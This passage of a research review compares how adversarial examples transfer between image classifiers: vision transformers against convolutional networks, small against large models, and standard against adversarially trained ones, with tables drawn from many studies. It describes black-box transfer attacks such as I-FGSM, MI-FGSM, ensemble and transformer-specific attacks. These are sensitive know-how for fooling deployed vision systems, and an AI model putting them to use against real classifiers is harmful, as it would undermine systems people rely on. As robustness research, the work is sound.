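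Hwang and colleagues restricted the accuracy, which removes only one of these differences. Their control experiments show how much another, the way a model is trained, can matter. They trained ResNet-50 and ViT-S repeatedly with new seeds, then with different optimizer settings. They also compared versions from different training regimes, including other kinds of data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and training without labels. The table shows their average scores converted back to transfer rates.

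| What differs between the models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random seed | 69% | 67% |
| Learning rate and similar settings | 57% | 68% |
| Training regime | 26% | 31% |

The corresponding figure for the 69 different architectures is 15%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture contributes more to the differences between models than training does. But they also note that the 69 models differ in seed, optimizer settings and part of the training regime, so architecture alone does not explain the drop from 69% to 15%. Changing only the training regime of a ResNet-50 already lowers the rate to 26%. Some of those regimes, such as pretraining on a billion unlabeled images, were more unusual than any used for the 69 models, so the 26% may exaggerate how much training contributes to the differences among them.

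Hwang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicts the similarity of two networks from 13 features, and found that the basic type of architecture mattered most. All 13 features describe the architecture or its input size, not the training. If transformers are usually trained with one recipe and convolutional networks with another, the model's estimate of the effect of architecture will include the effect of the recipe.

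The number of pairs can make the evidence for a family effect look stronger than it is. Su and colleagues' 306 rates come from only 18 models, and their VGG family consists of two very similar networks. To test whether the architecture makes VGG a strong source, adding a third VGG, trained by someone else with different settings, would be better than adding any number of targets.

The rows also make it hard to separate the effects of architecture and training. PiT-small-dist, the strongest source that Maho and colleagues single out, was trained by distillation. They don't single out the PiT-small in their collection that was trained without distillation, so training may contribute to PiT-small-dist's high transfer rates as much as architecture does.

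## Comparisons of convolutional networks and vision transformers

Hwang and colleagues' similarity score averages the two directions of transfer, so it can't show whether transformers or convolutional networks make better sources. Several studies since 2021 have measured the directions separately, and most found that examples made on a ViT fool convolutional networks more often than the reverse. The gap depends heavily on the attack and on which convolutional network is in the pair.

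### Three matrices from 2021

Mahmood and colleagues compared ViTs with two kinds of convolutional networks: Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are ResNets pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned, as the ViTs were, and ordinary ResNets without that pretraining. The study used eight models for each CIFAR dataset, including a hybrid of a ResNet and a transformer, and seven for ImageNet.

As in their tests of independently trained copies, each rate is the highest that any of three attacks achieved on 1,000 images that both models classify correctly. The perturbation budget on ImageNet was about 16/255.

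Examples made on the smaller BiT model, BiT-M-R50, fool ViT-L-16 on 5.7% of the CIFAR-10 images, 15.5% of the CIFAR-100 images and 11.8% of the ImageNet images. Examples made on ViT-L-16 fool BiT-M-R50 on 42.5%, 47.6% and 34.3%, respectively. The ImageNet figures are for a ViT-L-16 that takes 512×512 images. The gap is wider for the 224×224 version, with rates of 8.4% from BiT-M-R50 to ViT-L-16 and 40.0% from ViT-L-16 to BiT-M-R50.

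Averaging all the pairs in each group, without the hybrid, gives the following:

| Source → target | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT → BiT | 49.7% | 51.9% | 32.6% |
| BiT → ViT | 10.6% | 24.7% | 9.9% |
| ViT → ResNet | 15.7% | 10.8% | 36.7% |
| ResNet → ViT | 6.8% | 20.0% | 23.7% |
| ResNet → BiT | 17.0% | 28.9% | 40.2% |
| BiT → ResNet | 8.3% | 4.8% | 17.6% |

Part of the gap between ViTs and BiT models seems to come from BiT itself, because adversarial examples made on BiT models transfer poorly even to other convolutional networks. On ImageNet, the transfer rates in the two directions between BiT models and ResNets differ by about 23 points, as much as those between BiT models and ViTs, although neither BiT models nor ResNets have attention layers.

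The comparison with ordinary ResNets is less one-sided. The ViTs are better sources by 13 points on ImageNet and 9 points on CIFAR-10, but the ResNets are better by 9 points on CIFAR-100. Image size may affect the CIFAR results. ViT-B-32 divides its input into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the size of a whole CIFAR image, so the ViTs presumably take enlarged images. If the attack altered the enlarged image, shrinking it for a ResNet would blur some of the perturbation. But the same would happen on CIFAR-10, where the ViTs are still better sources, so blurring can't fully explain the reversal on CIFAR-100.

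Mahmood and colleagues conclude that examples transfer well within a group and poorly between groups. They note an exception on ImageNet, where examples made on either of the two BiT models fool the other only 28.0% and 24.9% of the time. Examples made on ResNet-50 fool BiT-M-R50 55.3% of the time, much more often than those made on the larger BiT model.

### Where other studies agree on the direction

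Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, ran I-FGSM with seven steps at 16/255 on ImageNet photographs. They tested ViTs, MLP-Mixer and ResNets, including ResNets pretrained on about a billion labelled web images. Like a ViT, MLP-Mixer cuts the image into patches, but it combines them with small fully connected networks instead of attention.

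Their rates include every misclassified image, so the table shows the increase in percentage points over each target's clean error on the same photographs.

| Patch-based network | Convolutional network | Patch-based → convolutional | Convolutional → patch-based |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | 24.7 | 8.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 2.9 |
| Mixer-B/16 | ResNet-50 | 25.0 | 14.6 |
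| ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50, web-pretrained | 16.8 | 6.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | ResNet-50, web-pretrained | 18.5 | 2.8 |
| Mixer-B/16 | ResNet-50, web-pretrained | 16.8 | 9.8 |

The difference is in the same direction for all six pairs. Subtracting the clean error matters most for ViT-L/16, which misclassifies 13.6% of the adversarial examples made on the ordinary ResNet-50 and 10.7% of the clean photographs.

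Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, found an asymmetry in the same direction using FGSM with budgets of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 26/255). They measured the target's error on adversarial versions of 1,000 test images. If they didn't first remove the images that the target misclassifies when clean, those errors account for some of the asymmetry, because three of their convolutional targets (VGG-16, MobileNet and ShuffleNet) have accuracies of 69% to 72% on clean images, while the three plain ViTs reach 76% to 79%.

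Adversarial examples also transfer better from ViTs to ResNets than the other way at a much smaller budget. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) let PGD change each value by only 1/255. Examples made on ViTs lowered the accuracy of four ResNets by 0.7 to 2.5 points, while those made on the ResNets lowered the accuracy of the ViTs by 0.2 to 0.6 points. If they used the same 1,000 images as in their white-box tests, the drops for the ViTs are net changes of two to six images. They conclude that adversarial examples do not transfer between the two types of network, which is a fair reading at this budget but clearly fails at 16/255.

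The asymmetry also appears in attacks that don't use gradients, so a peculiarity of the ViTs' gradients can't fully explain it. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Deforges, 2021) tested RayS and Square Attack, which only query the source model, and found that examples made on ViTs transferred to convolutional networks more often than the reverse. The paper suggests that the perturbations mainly disturb local details of the image, to which ViTs are less sensitive.

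*On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) describes transfer from ViTs as very low. This seems to conflict with the finding that adversarial examples transfer better from ViTs to ResNets than from ResNets to ViTs, but the paper examined how useful ViTs are as sources and did not set out to compare the two directions. In Benz and colleagues' matrix, ResNet-50 misclassifies 81.6% of the examples made on ResNet-18 and 31.7% of those made on ViT-B/16, so a ViT is a poor substitute for a ResNet when the target is another ResNet.

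Shao and colleagues report that at large budgets, examples made on ViTs could be even stronger than those made on convolutional networks. But in Benz and colleagues' matrix, every ResNet target is easier to fool with examples made on another ResNet than with examples made on a ViT. The attacks may explain the difference, since Shao and colleagues used a single step and Benz and colleagues used seven.

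### How much of the gap depends on the attack

In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues tested dozens of attacks on four transformers: a plain ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin, which restricts attention to small windows that shift from layer to layer. The table below gives each target's error on all the adversarial images, with ResNet-50 as the source, and includes Inception v3 as a convolutional target for comparison.

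| Attack | Inception v3 | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 32.8% | 11.9% | 14.1% | 18.7% | 19.4% |
| I-FGSM | 17.7% | 7.5% | 11.7% | 14.4% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 37.4% | 14.5% | 22.5% | 26.2% | 28.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | 57.3% | 31.9% | 47.0% | 54.5% | 53.5% |
| GRA | 81.9% | 46.3% | 61.9% | 72.9% | 70.9% |
| MEF | 91.4% | 68.4% | 80.8% | 88.7% | 88.3% |

GRA averages the gradients at several points around the current image and takes smaller steps where the sign of the gradient keeps flipping. MEF searches for images whose loss stays high under small changes. Both attacks fool ResNet-50 itself almost as reliably as I-FGSM does.

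I-FGSM may not transfer to the ViT at all. Its 7.5% includes photographs that the ViT misclassifies without any attack. Benz and colleagues' ViT-B/16 makes such clean errors on 9.3% of what appears to be the same set of photographs. The two ViTs may not be the same trained model, but the comparison suggests that most of the 7.5% could be clean error. Clean errors at a similar rate could explain only a small part of GRA's 46.3%.

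Swin's error is often closer to Inception v3's than to the plain ViT's. Under GRA, for example, Swin's error is 11 points below Inception v3's and 25 points above the ViT's. A study that used only a plain ViT would therefore overstate how well transformers in general resist adversarial examples from a ResNet.

Stronger attacks fool transformers almost as often as convolutional networks. OPS, which computes gradients on many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image, fools the ViT 90.6% of the time and Swin 96.3%, compared with 98.8% for VGG-16. Using more convolutional networks as sources also raises the transfer rates. When Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3 together, the basic version of the attack fooled the ViT 32.2% of the time and Swin 65.3%, more than twice as often as MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone. Transformers evidently share some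 of the weaknesses common to the four networks.

Mahmood and colleagues showed that one image can fool both types of network even when transfer between them is low. Their attack adds the gradients of a ViT and a BiT model, weighting the ViT's gradient by a map of where its attention falls. On CIFAR-10, the resulting images fooled ViT-L-16 72.7% of the time and BiT-M-R101x3 75.3% of the time. These aren't transfer rates, because the attack has full access to both networks. But they show that images that fool both models exist within the same perturbation limit, so transfer between the two is low because attacks on one model usually don't find those images.

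### Attacks designed for a transformer source

The standard attacks were developed on convolutional networks and may make poor use of a transformer's features. Naseer and colleagues argue that weak transfer from ViTs is due to a weak attack rather than weak features.

A ViT passes an image's patches and an extra vector, called the class token, through a series of blocks. Each block updates the token with information from the patches, and a final layer predicts the label from the token's last version. A standard attack increases the loss on this final prediction only. Earlier versions of the token influence the perturbation only indirectly, even though several already contain much of the information needed to classify the image.

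Naseer and colleagues turned the single ViT into a set of classifiers by attaching the final layer $g$ to every block. If $f_1, \dots, f_n$ are the blocks, in the order in which the image passes through them, then the classifier that stops after block $k$ is

$$\mathcal{F}_k(x) = g\big(f_k(\cdots f_2(f_1(x)))\big), \qquad k = 1, \dots, n$$

The attack then raises the loss of all $n$ classifiers. This resembles an attack on several source models, except that these classifiers share their weights.

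In the DeiT models that Naseer and colleagues tested (ViTs trained on ImageNet alone), the classifiers from the first six blocks have almost zero accuracy, because training aligns only the last class token with the final layer. They therefore trained a small additional module for each block, which combines the class token with spatial information from the patches. They report that adversarial examples made by attacking the refined classifiers transfer far better to both convolutional networks and other transformers.

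*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) presents an attack that ignores the part of the gradient that flows through the attention weights and alters only some of the patches at each step. Both restrictions are meant to prevent overfitting to the source model. The paper tests the attack on eight ViTs and seven convolutional networks, three of them robustly trained, and concludes that the features of the two types are less different than one might suspect.

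In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, that attack on a ViT fools ResNet-50 47.3% of the time. A later attack, which also scales down unusually large gradients inside the transformer, reaches 57.9%, and the best one, LL2S, reaches 76.8%. The benchmark's table of these attacks doesn't include plain I-FGSM or MI-FGSM on the ViT, so it is unclear how much of each rate is due to the attack's special design. Comparing the 76.8% with OPS's 90.6% in the opposite direction also doesn't establish which architecture is the better source, because the two attacks differ in far more than their source model.

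The transfer rates of these attacks also depend on which convolutional network is the target. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* (2023), which introduced the gradient-scaling attack, reports that every attack it tested transferred significantly less to convolutional networks than to transformers. But in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the same attack fools VGG-16 80.3% of the time and MobileNet-v2 76.1%, more often than it fools any of the other three transformers. It does worse on Inception v3 (61.4%) and ResNet-50 (57.9%). VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2 are also easily fooled by examples made on ResNet-50, so their high rates are probably due more to those two networks in particular than to convolution.

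### Accuracy and pretraining data

Differences in accuracy can't explain the asymmetry between ViTs and BiT models. Mahmood and colleagues tested every pair on images that both models classify correctly, and several of their models have almost the same accuracy. The models in this table also share a pretraining dataset, ImageNet-21K.

| Dataset | ViT and its accuracy | BiT model and its accuracy | ViT → BiT | BiT → ViT |
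| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B-32, 98.6% | R101x3, 98.7% | 62.0% | 8.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B-32, 91.7% | R101x3, 91.8% | 61.1% | 24.9% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B-16, 80.3% | R50, 79.9% | 40.8% | 9.8% |
| ImageNet | ViT-L-16 (512 pixels), 85.4% | R152x4, 85.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also matched the pretraining data, using 300 million images for both types of model, and the asymmetry remained. But their ResNets have the same unusual widths and depths as BiT, so both studies may have matched the data by using a kind of ResNet whose adversarial examples transfer poorly to any model.

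In Benz and colleagues' tests, web pretraining makes ResNet-50 harder to fool with examples made on ViT-B/16, which produce a rise of 16.8 points instead of 24.7. It doesn't make ResNet-50's own examples more effective against the ViT. The difference between the two directions shrinks from 16 to 11 points. More pretraining of the convolutional network therefore reduces the asymmetry without removing it, although these ResNets and ViTs learned from different images.

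Pretraining has a larger effect on the transfer rate in either direction. On CIFAR-10, examples from the ViTs fool the BiT models 49.7% of the time, compared with 17.0% for examples from ordinary ResNets. The ViTs share pretraining data with the BiT models, while the ResNets share convolution with them, so shared data seem to matter more than shared convolution on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the ResNets' examples fool BiT-M-R50 more often than the ViTs' do, about 55% of the time compared with about 38%. The ResNets in that test were trained on all of ImageNet instead of the much smaller CIFAR-10.

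A smaller experiment in Mahmood and colleagues' supplement compared source models of the same architecture with and without pretraining. The attacker used the target, ViT-L-16, to label 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a tenth of the set, and trained a source model on them. MI-FGSM examples from a ViT-B-32 pretrained on ImageNet-21K fooled the target 47.0% of the time. Without pretraining, the rate was 7.6%, lower than the 15.6% for a VGG-16. Sharing the transformer architecture was not enough for a high transfer rate. But a ViT that starts from random weights probably learns little from 5,000 images, so its low rate may be due to poor accuracy as much as to missing pretraining.

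### Attention, patches and fine detail

MLP-Mixer cuts the image into patches but has no attention, so it separates the effects of the two. Its examples raise ResNet-50's error by 25.0 points, about as much as ViT-B/16's examples do (24.7). A patch-based network therefore does not need attention to be a better source than a ResNet. Mixer's examples also transfer well to the ViT, raising its error by 24.6 points, compared with only 8.4 for ResNet-50's examples. This agrees with the clusters of Hwang and colleagues, in which attention-free networks were grouped with ViTs that use patches of the same size.

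Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that perturbations made on a ViT show a grid that lines up with the borders of its patches, while those made on a ResNet do not. A network that divides the image in the same places may respond more strongly to this grid, but they did not test this.

The hybrid model in Mahmood and colleagues' CIFAR experiments weakens the case that patches cause the asymmetry. In the usual version of this design, a ResNet processes the image first, and the transformer receives patches of the ResNet's output instead of raw pixels. On CIFAR-10, examples made on the hybrid fool the BiT models 59.5% of the time, while examples made on the BiT models fool the hybrid 6.0% of the time. The hybrid's examples also fool ordinary ResNets more often than the pure ViTs' examples do, at 27.9% compared with 15.7%. So a network can show the asymmetry without attention, as Mixer does, or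 with convolution before its attention layers.

Shao and colleagues offer a different explanation based on how finely a perturbation varies across the image. They split white-box PGD perturbations into a low-frequency part, which changes slowly from pixel to pixel, and a high-frequency part, which contains fine detail, and added only one part to the image. The table shows accuracy at a budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.6/255.

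| Model | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.8% | 33.4% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 59.0% | 3.3% |
| ViT-B/16 behind a ResNet | 79.0% | 7.3% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 60.0% | 6.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 76.4% | 6.8% |

ViTs resist high-frequency changes much better than the other networks. Shao and colleagues infer that attacks on a ViT have to rely less on fine patterns specific to one model, so the resulting examples transfer better. They also expect ViTs to be harder to fool with examples made on convolutional networks, because those examples contain more fine detail.

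The second part of this explanation fits the data better than the first. Mixer-B/16 is nearly as sensitive to high frequencies as the ResNet, and in Benz and colleagues' tests ResNet-50's examples fool it more often than they fool ViT-B/16. But Mixer's examples transfer to ResNet-50 as well as the ViT's do, and they should transfer less well if sensitivity to high frequencies made a model a poor source. The hybrid also conflicts with the first part, since a similar model in Mahmood and colleagues' experiments was an even better source than the pure ViTs.

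The results for Swin also suggest that how easily a target is fooled in general matters more than its type. In Shao and colleagues' white-box tests with AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001, Swin-S kept only 7.9% accuracy, compared with 39.8% for ViT-B/16 and 13.2% for the ResNet-50 variant. Swin is thus as easy to fool directly as a convolutional network, and in Wang and colleagues' benchmark it is almost as easy to fool by transfer. ConvNeXt, which borrows patch input and other features from transformers, kept 15.9%, so patch input alone evidently doesn't give a convolutional network the robustness of a ViT.

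### Matched training recipes

Transformers and convolutional networks are usually trained with different optimizers and data augmentation. Bai and colleagues tried to remove these differences in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021). According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), they paired DeiT-S with ResNet-50, which has a similar capacity, and trained both with the same optimizer and augmentation schedule. The transformer was then no more robust to adversarial attacks than the convolutional network. The ResNet reached similar robustness when trained with the transformer's recipe.

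Public versions of similar models differ widely in accuracy under attack. In Shao and colleagues' tests, DeiT-S kept 48.9% accuracy under PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.001, while the ResNet-50 variant kept 28.2%. Much of a ViT's apparent robustness may therefore come from its training.

This result concerns direct attacks, but it has a consequence for transfer. In the linear approximation of Demontis and colleagues, the two directions of transfer differ only in the length of the target's gradient, and a short gradient also makes a model harder to fool with a small direct attack. If matched training makes the two types of model equally hard to attack directly, it should also bring the transfer rates in the two directions closer together. However, the approximation does not account for the quality of the source model, which can have a large effect, as the results for BiT show. Testing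 this prediction would require transfer rates in both directions between models with matched training recipes.

Shao and colleagues deliberately did not match the recipes, arguing that a shared recipe can favour one architecture. They compared models that each architecture's designers had tuned individually. Their objection is fair, but training each architecture with both recipes would answer it by showing whether the asymmetry depends on the architecture or the recipe.

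The models can differ in more than architecture and training recipe. Benz and colleagues write that with public models it is nearly impossible to rule out every factor other than architecture. Tests with independently trained copies show that training runs also vary. Newer designs add more combinations to compare, and the eight standard models in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark include neither ConvNeXt nor a state-space model, which reads image patches in sequence and carries a running summary from one to the next.

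Image size can also produce a gap in transfer rates that looks like an effect of architecture. Examples made on Mahmood and colleagues' ViT-L-16 fool ViT-B-16 90.9% of the time when the source model takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, but only 28.0% when it takes 512 by 512. The rate on ResNet-50 falls from 43.7% to 28.4%, a drop of 15 points, which is larger than the average difference between ViT-to-ResNet and ResNet-to-ViT transfer on ImageNet.

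## Comparisons of small and large models

A model's size could affect both how often its adversarial examples fool other models and how easily it is fooled itself. Comparing a single pair of networks can't separate these effects. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) report in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* that ResNet-101's examples fool ResNet-18 57.2% of the time, compared with 43.4% in the other direction. The gap is probably due more to ResNet-18 being easy to fool than to ResNet-101 being a better source, because ResNet-18's examples transfer better on average than ResNet-101's to networks of other families.

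Studies measure a model's size (or "capacity") by its depth (the number of layers), its width (the number of units or channels in each layer) or its number of parameters (the values learned in training). These measures can rank models differently. For example, VGG-16 has more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-152 but about a tenth as many layers. Size is distinct from accuracy, although larger models in a family are usually more accurate.

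### Three pairs of ImageNet networks

Wu and colleagues used PyTorch's pretrained networks and 5,000 ImageNet images that every network in the experiment classifies correctly. The table averages their I-FGSM rates for a smaller and a larger network from each of three families, at a budget of 15/255 with five steps. Each average covers only the four networks from the other two families, so similarity within a family doesn't affect it.

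| Smaller / larger network | Other networks' error on its examples | Its own error on their examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 / ResNet-101 | 48.7% / 42.9% | 43.3% / 31.8% |
| DenseNet-121 / DenseNet-161 | 57.8% / 55.7% | 32.2% / 26.0% |
| VGG-13 / VGG-16 | 16.3% / 16.8% | 53.6% / 51.4% |

The results for targets are more consistent than those for sources. As a target, the larger network misclassifies fewer examples in all 12 comparisons behind the last column and in the 12 corresponding comparisons for FGSM. Examples made on the smaller ResNet transfer more often to three of the four targets, but those made on ResNet-101 transfer more often to DenseNet-161 (43.2% against 35.8%). The two VGGs are about equal as sources.

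The comparison covers only three pairs of networks, and the larger one in each pair is also more accurate. Restricting the test to images that all the networks get right doesn't fully remove this difference. The less accurate network probably gets some of those images right by a small margin, so a smaller change would fool it.

Wu and colleagues also plotted many source models by error and parameter count, and concluded that the strongest sources combine low error with few parameters. Wu and Zhu (2020) give the values in *Towards Understanding and Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. Against VGG-19, the I-FGSM rates for the five ResNets apparently fall from 49.0% for the shallowest to 34.6% and 37.4% for the two deepest. The lowest rates, 19.0% and 26.1%, apparently belong to SqueezeNet and AlexNet, the two least accurate sources. SqueezeNet is also by far the smallest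 source, so having few parameters does not help if the source is inaccurate.

Across model families, parameter count is a poor predictor of how well a model's adversarial examples transfer. The VGGs in Wu and colleagues' tests have over 130 million parameters and are weak sources, but Su and colleagues found two VGGs of about the same size to be the strongest sources of all. Parameter count can't explain this disagreement, but the different attack settings might, as might Wu and colleagues' use of batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers.

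### Depth on small images

On MNIST, Wu and colleagues varied only the depth of fully connected networks, with 500 units in every hidden layer. This table gives the percentage of FGSM examples with a perturbation budget of 40/255 that each target misclassifies.

| Hidden layers of the source ↓ / target → | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 62.9 | 62.9 | 64.4 |
| 2 | 52.9 | – | 48.3 | 49.4 |
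| 4 | 47.3 | 43.1 | – | 44.8 |
| 8 | 31.2 | 29.2 | 29.0 | – |

Here the depth of the source matters a great deal and the depth of the target hardly at all. The rates in any row differ by at most 4.6 points, while each column falls steeply. Accuracy can't explain much of the fall from two hidden layers to eight, because Wu and colleagues report that their MNIST networks all exceed 98% on test images. (The network with no hidden layers is presumably an exception, since it is a linear classifier.)

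The attack may have been weaker on the deepest network. All the networks were trained until they fit the training images perfectly, and a very confident network can have a loss so close to zero that its gradient is mostly rounding error. FGSM perturbations computed from that gradient would be less effective. The white-box rates would help check this, but the table omits them.

The CIFAR-10 results are less regular. FGSM examples from ResNet-20, ResNet-44 and ResNet-56 fool a DenseNet 71.6%, 65.8% and 40.3% of the time. Wu and colleagues find that examples from deeper models generally transfer less well, but against ResNet-20, those from ResNet-56 succeed slightly more often than those from ResNet-44 (66.2% against 65.4%). ResNet-44 and ResNet-56 have almost the same accuracy, 93.7% and 93.8%, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of depth. However, each was trained only once,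 so the 25.5-point gap on the DenseNet could be a peculiarity of one network.

### Noisy gradients

Wu and colleagues suggest that the gradient of a trained network contains local noise that doesn't carry over to other models. To remove some of it, they averaged the gradient over randomly perturbed copies of the image:

$$G(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x J(x + \xi_i, y)$$

Each $\xi_i$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 15 on the 0–255 scale, and $m$ is 20. The smoothed attack took five steps and the plain one 100, so both computed 100 gradients per image. The matrix includes a shallow and a deep ResNet, although the experiment wasn't designed to test model size. For each ResNet, the table averages transfer to and from DenseNet-121, VGG-13 and VGG-19.

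| Role and attack | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source, plain I-FGSM | 51.5% | 47.7% |
| Source, smoothed | 75.2% | 75.0% |
| Target, plain I-FGSM | 37.5% | 27.0% |
| Target, smoothed | 67.3% | 51.9% |

Smoothing the gradient removes the smaller network's advantage as a source, which suggests that the plain attack made poor use of ResNet-152. The larger network is still harder to fool. VGG-19 is a better source than VGG-13 under both attacks, by 2 to 3 points with the plain gradient and 7 to 8 with the smoothed one. Wu and colleagues' advice against deep source models therefore doesn't hold for every family, and may apply mainly to plain attacks.

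### Complexity at a fixed size

Demontis and colleagues are often cited for the claim that simple models make better sources. They define "complexity" as how closely a learning method can fit its training data. It can depend on the number of neurons, but also on regularization, which penalizes large weights. They warn that complexity can be compared only between models trained with the same learning method.

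Their image experiment used MNIST pictures of 8s and 9s. For each method, they trained a high-complexity and a low-complexity version with similar accuracy. The two neural networks were the same size, with two hidden layers of 50 units, and differed only in weight decay (0 and 0.01). They trained the source and target models on separate sets of 5,900 digits. All the attacks had the same L2 budget, unlike those of Szegedy and colleagues.

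The figures below are error rates on all the altered digits, averaged over 12 targets in the middle column and ten sources in the last. The L2 budget is 2 with pixel values from 0 to 1, which corresponds to an RMSD of at most 18 on the 0–255 scale. Error rates on the unaltered digits are 1% to 3%.

| Learning method | As source, high → low complexity | As target, high → low complexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
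| Linear SVM | 22% → 69% | 56% → 40% |
| Logistic regression | 31% → 51% | 57% → 55% |
| Ridge classifier (linear, fitted by least squares) | 21% → 43% | 68% → 62% |
| SVM with a nonlinear kernel | 57% → 68% | 31% → 27% |
| Neural network | 56% → 66% | 43% → 37% |

The low-complexity version is the better source and the harder target for all five methods. Demontis and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten splits of the data, and at a budget of 1, the low-complexity version's advantage as a source was statistically significant for every method.

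This is good evidence about regularization, but it doesn't show that smaller networks are better sources, because the neural network gained 10 points as a source while keeping the same number of parameters. Regularized and smaller models also behave differently as targets. Stronger regularization made Demontis and colleagues' models harder to fool, while the smaller ImageNet networks in Wu and colleagues' tests were easier to fool. Smoothness may be the common factor in the results for sources. Demontis and colleagues attribute the better transfer to smoother and more stable functions, and Wu and colleagues improved transfer by smoothing the gradient directly.

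### Size with family and accuracy held fixed

None of these studies establishes that model size affects transfer when family and accuracy are held fixed. They also differ on whether larger or smaller models are better sources of adversarial examples. In Liu and colleagues' study, examples made on ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 and GoogLeNet slightly more often than those made on ResNet-50, but the test used only 100 images. Mahmood and colleagues found that ResNet-164 was a stronger source than ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100.

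In two sets of tests, the size of a ViT made almost no difference to how often adversarial examples made on it fooled other models. Bhojanapalli and colleagues list 86 million parameters for ViT-B and 307 million for ViT-L. Examples made on the two models, both with 16-pixel patches, transferred at rates that differed by less than a percentage point, both to a ResNet-50 in Benz and colleagues' tests and to the smaller BiT model in Mahmood and colleagues' ImageNet tests.

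The same ViTs provide the best hint that size protects a target. In Benz and colleagues' tests, ResNet-50's examples raised the larger ViT's error only about a third as much as the smaller one's. Greater accuracy can't explain this, because the larger ViT made slightly more mistakes on clean photographs. In Mahmood and colleagues' tests, the gap between the two ViTs was only 1.4 points, which is within sampling error. Each study tested only one trained copy of each size.

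Larger models also tended to be harder to fool in white-box tests by Bhojanapalli and colleagues at a budget of 1/255, although for PGD on the models with the most pretraining data, the gains diminished beyond about 300 million parameters. Under the linear approximation, larger models should then have some protection against transfer too. The group's transfer tests can't confirm this, because they paired larger ViTs with larger ResNets and so changed both sizes at once. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reports less transfer between two wide adversarially trained networks than between two narrower ones, but it also changes both sizes at once.

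Recent studies haven't settled how model size affects transfer. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) used ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 among five sources, tested them on 11 targets, and found that examples from a deeper or more complex source don't always transfer better. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) used only the smaller variants of four families as sources, so it can't show whether larger ones would do better. A direct test would train several copies of each size with one recipe, match their accuracy, and test every copy as both a source and a target against a fixed set of other models. If nearly all examples transferred between depths, as Su and colleagues found at a very large budget, there would be too little room to see a difference.

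### More source models instead of larger ones

An attacker can also use extra computation to attack several source models at once. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), running MI-FGSM on four source models instead of three raised the success rate on all eight targets, four of them defended, and the average rose from 40.6% to 45.2%. The gain on undefended targets ranged from 2.8 points on ViT-B to 6.3 on DenseNet-121. A selective version, which apparently uses only three of the four models at each step, also averaged 45.2% and needed 13.3 GB of memory instead of 18.4 GB.

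*Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) extends this to a pool of 64 source models and reports that success grows predictably with the number of models attacked together. It tests the attacks on seven other networks, including Swin and ConvNeXt models. Some or all of the attacks may be targeted, so their success rates can't safely be compared with those of untargeted attacks.

*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) offers a theoretical reason. It treats the source models and the target as draws from one population of accurate models. The attacker wants a high average loss over the population but can compute only the average over $N$ sources:

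$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f_i(x), y)$$

The paper derives an upper limit on how far the resulting adversarial example can fall short of the best possible one. The limit tightens when the source models are more numerous, less complex, and less dependent on one another. A tighter limit doesn't guarantee better transfer in a given case, but it does mean that more than the number of models matters. Adding a ViT to three ResNets increases both the number of sources and their variety, so either change could explain a higher transfer rate.

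## Comparisons of standard and adversarially trained models

Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool with examples made on other models, and it also changes the examples an attacker can make on the model itself. Two recent studies measured both effects. They agree on which source models work best against adversarially trained targets but disagree on which work best against standard targets.

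### Defended and undefended models

Fenaux and colleagues used 18 models as sources and 163 others as targets. Their undefended models are ordinary public classifiers, and the defended ones come from RobustBench, a public benchmark of models built to resist small changes to an image, usually through adversarial training. For each dataset, they ranked the defended models by white-box accuracy under AutoAttack and used the least robust, the median and the most robust as sources.

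The table shows how far the target models' error rose above their clean error, in percentage points, averaged over nine attacks. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Source | Undefended targets, CIFAR-10 | Undefended targets, ImageNet | Defended targets, CIFAR-10 | Defended targets, ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 71.43 | 33.21 | 2.54 | 1.70 |
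| Defended, least robust | 14.72 | 5.36 | 7.15 | 3.41 |
| Defended, median | 20.85 | 8.16 | 9.00 | 4.22 |
| Defended, most robust | 22.23 | 7.75 | 8.27 | 4.38 |

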